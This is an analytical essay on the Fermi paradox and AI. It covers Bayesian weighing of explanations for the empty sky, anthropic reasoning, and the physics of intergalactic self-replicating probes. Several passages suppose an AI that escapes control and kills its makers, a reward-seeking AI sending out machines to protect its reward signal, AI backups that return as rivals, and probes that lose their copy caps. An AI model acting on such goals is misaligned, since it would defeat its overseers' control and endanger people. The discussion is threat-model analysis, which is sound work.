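The astrophysicist Sergey Popov has suggested that AI might make civilisations stay at home by making them more sensible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) summarises his argument, which he published in an article in May 2026. He argues that the largest decisions of an advanced civilisation become too complicated for its members, so they hand them over to AI. Biological beings might want to conquer the Galaxy for prestige or romance, but a rational AI would see no good reason to and would never start.

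Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, accepts that AI might put an end to projects of that kind. He denies that it would put an end to all expansion, because what is rational depends on what one wants. A civilisation that wanted to survive would have reason to keep copies of its knowledge, and perhaps the means to recreate its living things, near more than one star. Ivliev writes the condition as

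pV > c,

where p is the chance per billion years that a disaster in one place would end the civilisation if it had no backup, V is the value it puts on its own survival and knowledge, and c is the cost of making backups. Suppose that V is 1, that p is 1 per cent, and that the backups cost one millionth as much as survival is worth. The benefit is then 10,000 times the cost.

The inequality leaves out the danger that the backups might create. A copy of an AI that settled near a star 50 light years away would have to wait at least a century for an answer to a question. It might change, build up its own industry and come back as a rival. If d is the chance that the backups destroy the original, the condition becomes pV > c + dV. Whenever d is larger than p, the AI should stay at home, however few resources its probes need. This seems a better reason for restraint than Popov's, because it would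 apply to AIs with many different goals. In 1983, Carl Sagan and William Newman warned of a related danger, that probes able to copy themselves without limit could infect the Galaxy. Ivliev replies that a civilisation could limit the number of copies, inspect them on the spot and build in a way to shut them down.

Popov's argument explains the silence only if nearly every AI reaches the same decision. It is most plausible for an AI that gives good advice to a living civilisation, and least plausible for one that has escaped control and killed its makers, because an escaped AI could want almost anything. If it wanted as many paperclips as possible, it would value other stars as raw material, not for prestige. An AI that cared only about its own reward signal might be content with a single planet, but even it might send out machines to deal with anything that could one day interrupt the signal.

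The futurist John Smart has proposed that advanced civilisations turn inwards, towards ever denser and more efficient computing, and lose interest in the outside world. Ivliev answers that a civilisation could devote nearly all its resources to this and still send out a few probes as insurance. It would send none only if it always valued more computing at home above even the smallest amount of insurance. Some civilisations might, but it is hard to see why all of them would.

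### Perhaps AI spreads quietly

An AI might also travel without doing anything that we could notice from a distance. Ivliev works out how little it would need. A probe with a mass of 10 kilograms, moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light, has a kinetic energy of

½mv² ≈ 4.5 × 10^13 joules,

or about 12.5 gigawatt-hours. A square kilometre of solar panels in space, as far from the Sun as Earth is, receives that much energy in about nine hours. At 10 per cent of the speed of light, the probe needs 100 times as much. These figures leave out the energy wasted in launching the probe and whatever it needs to slow down at the other end. Even if those made the slower probe a thousand times more expensive, it would use only about a year's sunlight on the same panels.

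| Speed of the probe | Time to travel 100 light years | Time to cross the Galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent of light speed | 10,000 years | 10 million years |
| 10 per cent of light speed | 1,000 years | 1 million years |

There are about 10,000 stars within 100 light years of the Sun. A civilisation could send a probe to each of them by launching one a year for 10,000 years. Ivliev estimates that if each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. Even ten million years is only about a thousandth of the age of the Galaxy.

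The probes might hibernate for long periods, communicate rarely and keep away from living planets. Astronomers would not see them with the methods used to look for much larger projects. One survey of infrared light from other galaxies found no obvious case of a civilisation using most of its galaxy's starlight and giving it off as heat. The result rules out very little about small, cold machines. Ivliev recommends looking for artefacts on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits, where people have hardly searched.

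Ivliev thinks it simpler to suppose that no old civilisation within reach of us ever got as far as sending out machines than that the Galaxy is full of quiet ones. He places the filter before what he calls "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", the point at which machines can mine, manufacture and make their own repairs away from their home planet with little help. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from this. His view is compatible with Garrett's, since AI might be what usually stops civilisations from reaching that point, but only if the AI does not reach it either.

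AIs might spread through the galaxy without being conspicuous, but this would explain why we see none only if all of them did so. If a hundred AIs spread quietly and one used every star it reached, we would notice the one. It might also come to outnumber the others, because machines that use more energy can build more copies of themselves. Perhaps the first quiet AI to spread also stopped anyone else from being conspicuous, in which case the silence would depend on the preferences of one civilisation, and the others would not have to share them. No evidence supports this idea, and it would be hard to test, since machines able to police a galaxy could presumably hide from us.

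### Perhaps AI soon becomes undetectable

In *Blink and you'll miss it*, Garrett (2025) now offers an explanation that does not require civilisations to die out. He assumes that we can recognise only a certain range of technology. We cannot detect a civilisation below that range because it is too weak, or one above it because we do not know how to look for the methods it uses. If AI speeds up progress, a civilisation passes through the range so quickly that we are unlikely to be looking at the right time.

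He assumes that a civilisation's level of technology, K, grows exponentially at a rate α. The time for which we could detect it is then

τ = (1/α) × ln(K_max / K_min),

where K_min and K_max are the bottom and top of the range. Garrett guesses that technology improves about a millionfold between the two. That takes about 20 doublings, so the window is simply 20 times as long as technology takes to double. He then puts τ in the Drake equation in place of L. With the same optimistic values as before, the number of civilisations that we could detect now is about 0.01τ.

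| Technology doubles every | α (per year) | Civilisation detectable for about | Detectable now in the Galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.007 | 2,000 years | 20 |
| 25 years | 0.03 | 500 years | 5 |
| 5 years | 0.14 | 100 years | 1 |
| 1 year | 0.7 | 20 years | 0.2 |

Garrett associates a doubling time of 100 years with a pre-industrial society, 25 years with the second half of the twentieth century, and 5 years with the sort of progress AI is beginning to make possible. A year or less might be typical of a self-improving superintelligence. The length of the window depends much less on the guess of a millionfold range than on the doubling time. A range a billion times wider would make the window only two and a half times as long.

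Our own history gives some support for this. Within 50 years, people went from a few powerful transmitters that broadcast in all directions to billions of weak mobile devices using complicated digital signals, which from another star would look much more like noise. Garrett also argues that civilisations that develop slowly stay detectable for longer, so the first one we find will probably be a slow one.

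Garrett concludes in both his 2024 and 2025 papers that there are only one or two civilisations we could hear, but for different reasons. In the 2024 paper, AI destroys the rest within 200 years. In the 2025 paper, the rest have moved on from radio, and they may be numerous and extremely old. Garrett calls this second explanation a "transcendence filter". Radio searches cannot distinguish between the two explanations, so their failure to find anything is no reason to prefer the one in which AI destroys civilisations.

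The later model has its own weakness, because some of what a civilisation does gets no harder to see as its technology improves. Any machine that uses energy gives off heat. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, and the Sun produces nearly 4 × 10^26. If an AI's energy use doubled every 25 years from our present level, it would be using the whole output of a star like the Sun after about 1,100 years. It would still give off heat then, even if its radio signals had vanished. Garrett accepts that structures around stars could last for millions of years, that old beacons might go on transmitting after their builders had lost interest, and that an advanced AI might choose to build better beacons. He recommends searching for such lasting signs as well as for messages.

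The model also deals only with signals from far away. A civilisation that had changed how it communicates could still have spread to our part of the Galaxy, and its machines would then be here whether or not we could understand their messages. To explain why we have found no such machines, we would have to combine Garrett's idea with another explanation, such as that civilisations prefer to stay at home.

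### Could several explanations work together?

Several explanations together could account for the empty sky even if each has exceptions. Suppose that 99 per cent of Garrett's 100 million civilisations are ruined before their machines can manage without them. Of the remaining civilisations or machine successors, 99 per cent never leave their own star, and 99 per cent of those that do leave stay quiet. That leaves 100, which is still too many. But if life or intelligence is only a thousandth as common as in Garrett's optimistic figures, the expected number falls to 0.1, and we should expect to see no other civilisation in our galaxy. Even if AI caused all the ruin in this example, it would account for only two of the nine factors of ten in the total reduction.

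The example treats the steps as independent, but they are probably linked. An AI whose goals called for unlimited energy would have a strong reason to keep its factories running, leave its home system, and use every star it reached. The few AIs that completed one step would therefore tend to be the ones most likely to complete the next. Other galaxies make the lack of sightings even harder to explain. If a hundred thousand galaxies were like ours, an average of 0.1 conspicuous civilisations in each would make about ten thousand, and the largest might be visible from Earth.

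## What does the absence of visible aliens say about our own chances?

If we see no aliens because AI destroyed their civilisations, we should expect it to destroy ours too. If we see none because intelligent life almost never evolved, we can learn nothing about AI from their absence. Which explanation to believe depends on how well each predicts what astronomers see and how plausible each was before anyone looked. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines the two.

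### Three explanations

To apply the rule, we give each hypothesis a starting probability, called its prior. We multiply each prior by the hypothesis's likelihood, which is the chance of finding the evidence if the hypothesis is true. We then scale the results to add up to 100 per cent, which gives the new probabilities, called posteriors.

The table does this for three explanations of the silence, with equal priors and invented likelihoods.

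| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of silence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations are rare from the start | 1/3 | 1 | 52% |
| They are common, and AI ends them, machines included | 1/3 | 0.9 | 47% |
| They are common, and expanding AI replaces them | 1/3 | 0.01 | 0.5% |

The 0.9 is below 1 because there is a small chance that we would have noticed a doomed civilisation during its short life. The 0.01 is low because machines that spread through the stars should be about as visible as their makers would have been.

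The silence nearly rules out the expanding-AI hypothesis but barely changes the relative odds of the other two. Someone who initially thought rarity eight times as likely as ruin by AI would now think it about nine times as likely. The 47 per cent figure therefore mostly reflects the assumption of equal priors and is not a measured risk.

If civilisations are rare, we have to judge the danger from evidence on Earth, such as how AI systems behave in tests. Suppose this evidence gives a 10 per cent chance that AI destroys both us and itself, leaving aside the other ways it could go wrong. Suppose also that if either of the other hypotheses is true, we will share the usual fate. With these numbers, the absence of visible aliens raises the chance that AI ends our civilisation, machines included, from about 37 per cent to 52 per cent. But it lowers the chance that humans lose out, whether or not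 the machines carry on, from 70 per cent to 53 per cent. Both changes occur because the absence of visible aliens counts against a future in which the machines thrive without us.

The result also depends on which hypotheses it includes. For example, civilisations might be common, survive AI and live quietly. Adding this hypothesis, with the same prior as the others and a likelihood of 0.9, gives it a posterior of 32 per cent and lowers the chance that AI ends our civilisation from 52 per cent to about 36 per cent.

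### Civilisations that arrive soon after their light

The likelihood of 0.01 assumes that we would see an expanding AI if there were one. But an AI that spread at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after the first light from its expansion.

Once an expanding civilisation arrived here, nobody like us would evolve. We must therefore live somewhere that no expansion has reached, and if expansions are fast, few such places have one in view. If expanding civilisations began at a steady rate everywhere, and space itself were not expanding, then a share v³ of those whose light had had time to reach us would have arrived too, where v is their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. That share is one in eight at half the speed of light. At 99 per cent, it is 97 in 100, and we could be here to see only the other three.

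Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, build a model of the universe around this selection effect. In the model, "grabby" civilisations expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and stop only when they meet one another. The model has three unknowns: how often such civilisations begin, how steeply their chance of beginning rises with time, and how fast they spread.

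The reason to think expanding civilisations exist is that humanity seems to have appeared very early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some about two thousand times longer. If a planet has to get through n improbable steps to produce a civilisation, its chance of finishing within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Nearly all civilisations should then arise in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars, unless such planets are unsuitable or something prevents it. In the model, expanding civilisations prevent it by filling the universe fairly soon, so any civilisation that evolves in empty space has to do so before then.

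Hanson and colleagues estimate each unknown from something we can observe. On a planet that completes all n steps in time, each step takes the same time on average, and the time left over at the end has that same average. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years by the time it can no longer support complex life. The 1.1 billion years remaining suggest about four steps, and the 0.4 billion years before life appeared suggest about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use six as a cautious middle value. They estimate how often expanding civilisations appear by assuming that our own date is typical of the dates at which they begin, and how fast they expand from the fact that we see none.

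"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that expanding alien civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, that each will eventually control between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. The paper estimates that they expand at more than half the speed of light. Speeds below a third of the speed of light are hard to reconcile with the absence of visible aliens.

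Including this effect in the example raises the third likelihood from 0.01 to 0.5. The posteriors become about 42 per cent for rarity, 37.5 per cent for ruin and 21 per cent for replacement by expanding AI, which is again a serious possibility.

But "common" now means numerous across the universe, not within our own galaxy. If our galaxy alone had produced millions of expanding civilisations, one would have reached Earth long ago at almost any speed. The model has only about one such civilisation per million galaxies, so we would expect no others in ours. The third hypothesis is therefore viable again, but as a kind of rarity hypothesis.

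The figure of 0.5 is also conditional on our being here to look. If expanding civilisations already occupy half the universe, there was only an even chance that our region would still be unoccupied. Someone who includes this chance in the evidence should halve the likelihood again, to 0.25, which lowers the third posterior to about 12 per cent.

Ivliev questions the assumption that expanding civilisations would be obvious, and thinks the model limits their number more than their appearance. Hanson and colleagues also consider the possibility that these civilisations change the regions they occupy only subtly. In that case, we could no longer work out how fast they expand from the fact that we don't see them, and astronomers might find faint circular borders on the sky where occupied regions begin.

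In the model, our own prospects depend on R, the number of quiet civilisations for each one that expands. R must be above 10,000 for us to expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, and above ten million for us to expect one now, if each lasts a million years. A higher R would therefore improve our chances of picking up a neighbour's radio signals, but it would also mean that we are less likely to reach the stars. If R were small, a civilisation at our stage would have a good chance of expanding, and we would expect our galaxy to be otherwise empty. This is less comforting for humans, because the model would work equally well if AI had replaced the makers of every expanding civilisation.

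### How sure was anyone that there would be aliens?

The absence of visible aliens is surprising only to someone who was confident that aliens existed. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this confidence came from misusing the Drake equation. People usually multiply together a single best guess for each factor, as if they were certain of every one.

An invented example shows how much difference it makes to account for uncertainty instead of just multiplying best guesses. In this example, the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, and all we know about each is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. On that estimate, we would expect 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we draw each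 factor at random from its range and repeat the calculation many times, the galaxy is empty in 21 per cent of cases, because a few low draws together are enough to make civilisations extremely scarce.

The real uncertainty is far greater, mostly because nobody knows how hard it is for life to begin. As a rough illustration, suppose life needed one particular chain of molecular units, each of which could be any of four kinds. A chain of 50 units would form by chance about once in 10³⁰ attempts, and a chain of 300 about once in 10¹⁸⁰. Chemists do not know how long the chain had to be, how many different chains would have worked, or whether some process made the right ones more likely. Sandberg and colleagues take the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins to be uncertain by a factor of at least 10²⁰⁰.

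"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a range of values for each factor. The average number of civilisations in the galaxy is then 27 million, but the median is 0.32, because a few very optimistic combinations raise the average. The paper puts the chance that we are alone at 52 per cent for the galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe. When it samples from other scientists' published guesses instead of its own ranges, the figures are 30 and 10 per cent.

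These figures don't take account of astronomical observations. When Sandberg and colleagues add that evidence using Bayes' rule, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy becomes 53 per cent if the only evidence is an unsuccessful search of 1,000 stars, and 99.6 per cent if the evidence is that nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe ranges from 39 to 85 per cent.

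They then ask which factors we should revise in light of the silence. If a product has to be very small, a factor that is uncertain across 200 orders of magnitude is much more likely to be the reason than one that is uncertain across only eight. In their calculation, the median for the origin of life falls by up to 37 orders of magnitude, while the median lifetime of a civilisation falls by about half at most. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon die out.

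This seems right given their ranges, but those ranges leave little room for a universal disaster. They allow civilisations to last from 100 years to 10 billion, and never put the share that become detectable below one in a hundred. Someone who thinks that AI ruins all but one civilisation in a hundred million would reject those limits. Sandberg and colleagues accept that their conclusion could change if that share proved radically uncertain, or if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about our past to less than seven orders of magnitude. Narrowing it that far would take an enormous advance in biology. Making the share radically uncertain would take only a convincing argument that AI could be so reliably fatal, though no one has made one yet.

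Some scientists still use narrow ranges. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (Bertolami, 2025) assumes that each step from planets to civilisations has at least a one in ten chance once the previous step has happened. Before the calculation begins, that assumption rules out most of the ways we could be alone.

### Were the steps to humanity improbable?

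The case that intelligent life is rare often rests on an argument that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of some ten billion years. Carter could see no reason why the time evolution takes, which depends on biology, should be close to the lifetime of a star, which depends on physics. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, the few planets where it does evolve will tend to have used much of the time available, as ours did. Carter concluded that our evolution included one or at most two "hard steps", which never happen on most planets. Later writers have suggested more, including the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans.

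*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) offers a different reason why intelligent life appeared so late on Earth, which is that the early atmosphere had too little oxygen. People need at least 53 per cent of the present oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent. The air has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of Earth's history. If microbes were bound to oxygenate the air eventually, and evolution moved quickly once they had, a civilisation that smelts metal could not have appeared much sooner, and none of the evolutionary steps leading to it need have been unlikely.

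Supporters of hard steps point out that each of these events seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that other attempts may have left no trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella chromatophora* acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. It has only two known photosynthetic relatives. If all three species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know the step had happened twice. The first species to succeed may also stop others from following, by taking the available food and space or by changing the environment. For example, oxygen would now destroy the chemistry from which life probably began.

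Mills and colleagues have shown that one can explain the timing without hard steps, so the timing is weaker evidence of rarity than many people had supposed. They do not claim to have disproved hard steps, and they admit that a planet may need a particular size or composition for oxygen to build up. In that case, civilisations might be rare because few planets are suitable.

If they are right that the steps were likely, the silence becomes more worrying. If the prior for rarity in the first example is lowered from a third to 10 per cent, and the rest is divided equally, the posterior for ruin by AI rises from 47 per cent to nearly 80. Fossils on Mars would be bad news for the same reason. They would suggest that life begins easily and that the obstacle comes later, though they would mean much less if that life was related to ours, since rocks have travelled between the two planets. Telescopes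 may provide a better test. If oxygen-rich air is found to be common on old, Earth-like planets, several of the proposed hard steps will look easy.

### Does our own existence count as evidence?

Carter also argued that we cannot infer how easily life begins from its existence on Earth, because we would find ourselves on a living planet either way. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, objects that Carter takes the evidence for granted before evaluating it. Whitmire argues that Earth was an ordinary planet of its type before life began, and that life was more likely to appear on it if life begins easily. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) accepts this but notes that one planet is only one data point.

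Life's early appearance on Earth is only weak evidence that life is common. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) explains that if later steps take a very long time, observers can arise only on planets where the first step happened to come soon. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, agree that the early start does not rule out the possibility that life is rare.

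These disagreements stem from a more general one about what people should infer from the fact that they exist. Under the self-indication assumption, they should favour hypotheses on which there are more observers. For example, if a fair coin decides whether one person is created (tails) or two (heads), the assumption implies that anyone who finds that they exist should think heads twice as likely as tails.

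Grace (2010) drew an alarming conclusion from this rule in the blog post *SIA doomsday*. She imagines three equally likely worlds, each with three planets and three stages of development: early life, a civilisation like ours, and one that spreads through space. A filter stops two of the planets in each world, but the point at which it does so differs from world to world. We are at the middle stage.

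| Where the filter is | Planets that reach each stage | Total | Self-indication | Self-sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before early life | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 20% | 35% |
| Between early life and a civilisation like ours | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 20% | 21% |
| After a civilisation like ours | 3, 3, 1 | 7 | 60% | 45% |

Grace first multiplies each world's probability by its total population, which gives 3 : 5 : 7. She then multiplies by the share of that population at our stage, which is 1/3, 1/5 or 3/7. The result is 1 : 1 : 3, so the filter is probably still ahead of us. With a million planets in each world instead of three, the ratio would be 1 : 1 : 1,000,000. Hanson, who had found uses for self-indication, reported the result in a blog post titled *Very Bad News*.

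Self-indication drastically changes the odds of the three explanations of the silence. Suppose our galaxy has one civilisation at our stage if such civilisations are rare, and 100 million if they are common. Self-indication then multiplies the weight of the two "common" hypotheses by 100 million. With the original likelihoods, the probability of ruin by AI rises from 47 per cent to about 99 per cent, and the probability of rarity falls almost to zero. Sandberg and colleagues found the silence unsurprising because of the huge uncertainty about the origin of life. That uncertainty no longer helps to explain the silence, because self-indication gives almost no weight to worlds in which life hardly ever begins.

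Even then, a filter ahead of us need not be a disaster. The filter is whatever stops civilisations from spreading visibly, so a peaceful society that stayed at its own star for a billion years would also have been stopped by it. If the hypothesis that civilisations survive quietly has the same prior and likelihood as the hypothesis that they are ruined, self-indication raises both equally and leaves each with a probability of about 50 per cent.

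The main rival to self-indication is the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers in some group, known as the reference class. Worlds with more observers get no extra weight, so only the shares in Grace's example count. The filter is then more likely to be behind us (55 per cent) than ahead, although the position just ahead is still the most likely of the three.

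These figures change with the reference class. If it contains only civilisations at our stage, the share is 100 per cent in every world and the probabilities stay equal. If it contains everyone, and a civilisation that spreads through space has a trillion times as many members as one planet does, the result is 1 : 1 : 3, the same as under self-indication. This resembles the Doomsday Argument, in which people take their early place among all the humans who will ever live as a sign that there will not be many more. *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* notes the similarity. Self-indication cancels the original Doomsday Argument, because it favours a larger population by exactly as much as being early counts against one, but it does not cancel Grace's argument.

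Both rules lead to conclusions that most people find hard to accept. Brewer and colleagues describe a "presumptuous philosopher" who uses self-indication and so strongly prefers theories with more observers. If one theory of the universe predicted a trillion times as many observers as another, the philosopher would be almost certain it was true before physicists had done an experiment. In *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, Ćirković finds none of the arguments for self-indication compelling. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects self-indication has to accept the Doomsday Argument and even stranger conclusions.

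Brewer and colleagues propose a rule that combines the two. Under this rule, a woman called Alice should consider both the chance that somebody with all her memories exists and the chance that, out of all observers, she is the one doing the reasoning. The first chance rises with the number of people like her, and the second falls as the total number of observers grows. In Grace's three worlds, this gives the same answer as self-sampling with everyone in the reference class. They argue that the choice of class does not affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough, but leave a formal treatment for later work.

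Other critics accept self-indication but dispute what follows from it. *SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace's example leaves out time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and how much we can infer about a filter from an empty sky depends on how long other civilisations have had to fill it. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues that a surviving civilisation might run computer simulations of vast numbers of people with experiences like ours. If we should favour worlds with more such people, we should favour those in which somebody survived to run the simulations. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who takes self-indication seriously, though its conclusion is also extraordinary.

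Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, compares three rules for anthropic reasoning and finds that two of them reliably increase the expected risk of extinction, while self-sampling gives different results with some parameters. She concludes that we should expect extinction more than we otherwise would, as long as we are confident that one of the three rules is correct. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, offers a version of the Doomsday Argument that he says gives the same result under self-indication and self-sampling. That agreement gives his argument some support, but both rules are disputed and a third might be correct.

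It is hard to see what could settle the dispute. If someone tossed Grace's coin a thousand times, about 500 heads would create 1,000 people and about 500 tails would create 500. About two-thirds of the people would exist because of heads, but only about half of the tosses would have been heads. More tosses would not resolve the disagreement, because everyone already accepts both figures and disagrees only about which one a person should use if they know only that they exist.

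A reader who initially gives rarity a 90 per cent chance, and the other two hypotheses 5 per cent each, would still put ruin by AI at about 5 per cent after learning that no aliens are visible. If the same reader gave self-indication a one in five chance of being the right rule and averaged the results, the figure would be about 24 per cent. That increase comes entirely from the rule, not from astronomical observations.

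## Could AI built on one planet endanger civilisations on others?

To harm a civilisation elsewhere, an AI system would have to send something across space. Known physics allows machines to travel between stars and galaxies, and messages to travel faster still. Nobody has built a machine that can land on an asteroid and make copies of itself, but no known law of physics forbids it. A disaster that spreads by destroying space itself is much more speculative and may be impossible.

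### Sending machines to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to send machines to every galaxy within reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task they can perform. An acorn can weigh as little as a gram, yet builds a large structure that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore chose a "replicator" of 30 grams, including its AI and robot arms, which would land on an asteroid and build what it needed there. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, from a design published in 1980.

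Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, would give each probe its speed, so it would need fuel only to slow down. The speed v that a rocket can lose is

v = c · tanh(s · ln(m₀/m₁)),

where c is the speed of light, m₀ and m₁ are the masses before and after braking, and s is a measure of how well the rocket uses its fuel. For nuclear fission s is about 0.04. To stop from half the speed of light, a fission rocket must start with about a million times its final mass, which is 31 tonnes for a 30-gram replicator. Stopping from 80 per cent of the speed of light would take a million times more again, so faster probes need fusion or antimatter.

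| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass at launch | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Sunlight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The last column shows how long the Sun would take to supply the energy if solar panels surrounded it, turned a third of its light into useful power, and fed launchers that wasted half of that. The launchers would then deliver about 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts. For the fission probes, the sum is

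(2.3 × 10⁸ probes × 4.9 × 10²⁰ joules) ÷ (6.3 × 10²⁵ watts) ≈ 1,800 seconds.

The panels would be made from material mined on Mercury. One square kilometre of panels would power the first mines, and the metal from those mines would go into more panels to power more mines. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years to turn each batch of rock into working panels, and calculate that the whole planet would be used up in 31 years. With 500-tonne replicators instead of 30-gram ones, the launches would take between about 900 and 11,400 years of sunlight, which is still very little time on a cosmic scale.

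They think their weakest assumptions concern the rockets' efficiency and the dust between galaxies. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit like a grenade. The number of probes that must set out for one to arrive is

e^(dAρ),

where d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front, and ρ is the number of dangerous specks in each unit of space. For the fastest probes this comes to about 31, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40. But if there were ten times as much dust, it would be more than 700 trillion. They accept that it would then be hard to get beyond our own small group of galaxies. Much slower probes could still cross the Milky Way.

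People might never agree on such a project, but an escaped AI that wanted more matter and energy would not need their agreement. Fear could also be a motive. Armstrong and Sandberg describe civilisations that would be happy to leave the universe empty but occupy it in case somebody else does so first. If two civilisations did this, each would see the other's precautionary probes as an attack.

### What would happen to the planets it reached

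An AI could kill the plants and animals on a planet without touching it. If its probes took apart a lifeless planet close to a star and used the material to surround the star with panels, the panels would absorb the light and give off most of the energy as infrared radiation. A planet like Earth, further out, might stay warm, but its plants could not live on infrared, and the animals that ate them would starve.

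An AI could also prevent future civilisations from evolving. A probe that reached Earth two billion years ago would have found microbes and no sign that their descendants would build telescopes. An AI that spared every civilisation it found but used all the other planets might still prevent thousands of civilisations from evolving without anyone ever knowing.

An expanding AI could take most of the matter and energy that a young civilisation could ever reach, without coming near its home. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated where the boundary would form between two expanding civilisations. If we could see another civilisation expanding, its expansion would almost certainly limit how far we could go, and even an extreme distance between us would make surprisingly little difference.

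Earth's own history is some evidence against machines that seek out and destroy young civilisations. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. Sending probes everywhere would take few resources, so such machines would have missed very few planets. Our survival alone is weak evidence against them, because we could only have evolved on a planet they had missed. But the planets they missed would probably be in remote or unusual places, and Earth does not seem to be in one.

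### How far the harm could spread

The expansion of space limits which civilisations an AI from Earth could reach. Distant galaxies are moving away from us at an increasing rate, and light that leaves Earth today will never reach most of them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that this light can reach only galaxies now within 16.5 billion light years. He calls this region the "affectable universe". It contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5 per cent of those we can observe.

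A probe that maintained a tenth of the speed of light could reach only about 20 million galaxies, because it would get a tenth as far as light, and a sphere with a tenth of the radius has a thousandth of the volume. Maintaining speed is difficult, because a coasting probe slows down relative to the galaxies around it as space expands. Ord says this can halve the distance it covers. This is why Armstrong and Sandberg's coasting fission probes get only about 4 billion light years instead of 8.

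Because of this limit, nothing that leaves Earth now could ever reach a civilisation 30 billion light years away. But some galaxies are within reach of both Earth and that civilisation, and an AI from Earth could take them before the civilisation's ships arrived. Only when two civilisations are more than 33 billion light years apart are there no galaxies that both could reach.

Delaying an AI's departure by a million years would protect hardly anyone, because it could still reach all but about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies it could reach today. After about 150 billion years, though, each group of galaxies will be cut off from the others, so a disaster in one could not spread to another.

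These figures are based on the assumption that the dark energy behind the accelerating expansion keeps a constant density. When Ord wrote, measurements were consistent with this but had not ruled out the alternatives. If the expansion stopped accelerating, the number of galaxies an AI could reach would have no fixed limit.

### Machines that copy themselves without limit

In 1983, Sagan and Newman warned that self-copying probes might infect the Galaxy. The danger comes from repeated doubling. The 500-tonne machine designed in 1980 would have needed 500 years to copy itself. If every copy did the same, the number of machines would double every 500 years. After about 118 doublings, or 59,000 years, they would in theory weigh as much as all the stars in the Milky Way. In practice, they would run out of nearby material long before that, and would spread only as fast as they could travel.

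Sagan and Newman suggested that advanced civilisations might avoid building self-replicating machines. Ivliev proposes capping the number of copies and sending probes that repair themselves, scavenge for materials and make most of their own parts, but depend on a stock of spares for the rest. A probe that cannot make its own computer chips, for example, would have to stop multiplying soon after its supply ran out.

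A cap on copying works only if it is itself copied accurately. Ivliev's programme might eventually involve a billion probes. If each had a one in a million chance of a fault that removed its cap, about a thousand would have no cap, and one would be enough to start an infection. If the chance were one in a trillion, the chance of even one such probe would be about 0.1 per cent. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would also help, because it sends probes straight to their targets and needs only two or three generations. That would leave little time for faults to build up or for natural selection to favour the probes that copied themselves fastest.

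All of this applies only to accidents. An AI whose goals called for as many copies as possible would deliberately leave out the cap on copying, and only other machines that had arrived earlier could stop it.

In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) thinks that language models suit the human social world but not the physical one, because they do not learn by sensing things and acting on them. A self-replicating probe would need AI that could connect its ideas to the physical objects around it, such as rocks and tools. But Ellery thinks such AI might lead to superintelligence, which could then compete with people for resources. The probe's AI would therefore have to be capable enough to build a factory on an asteroid nobody had seen before, yet unable or unwilling to do harm.

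He may be wrong about language models, but the conflict would remain whatever kind of AI the probe used. Distance makes it worse, because once a probe was more than about 8 billion light years away, the expansion of space would stop its reports from ever reaching home. The probe's makers would have to give it the right goals before launch and could never check whether they had succeeded.

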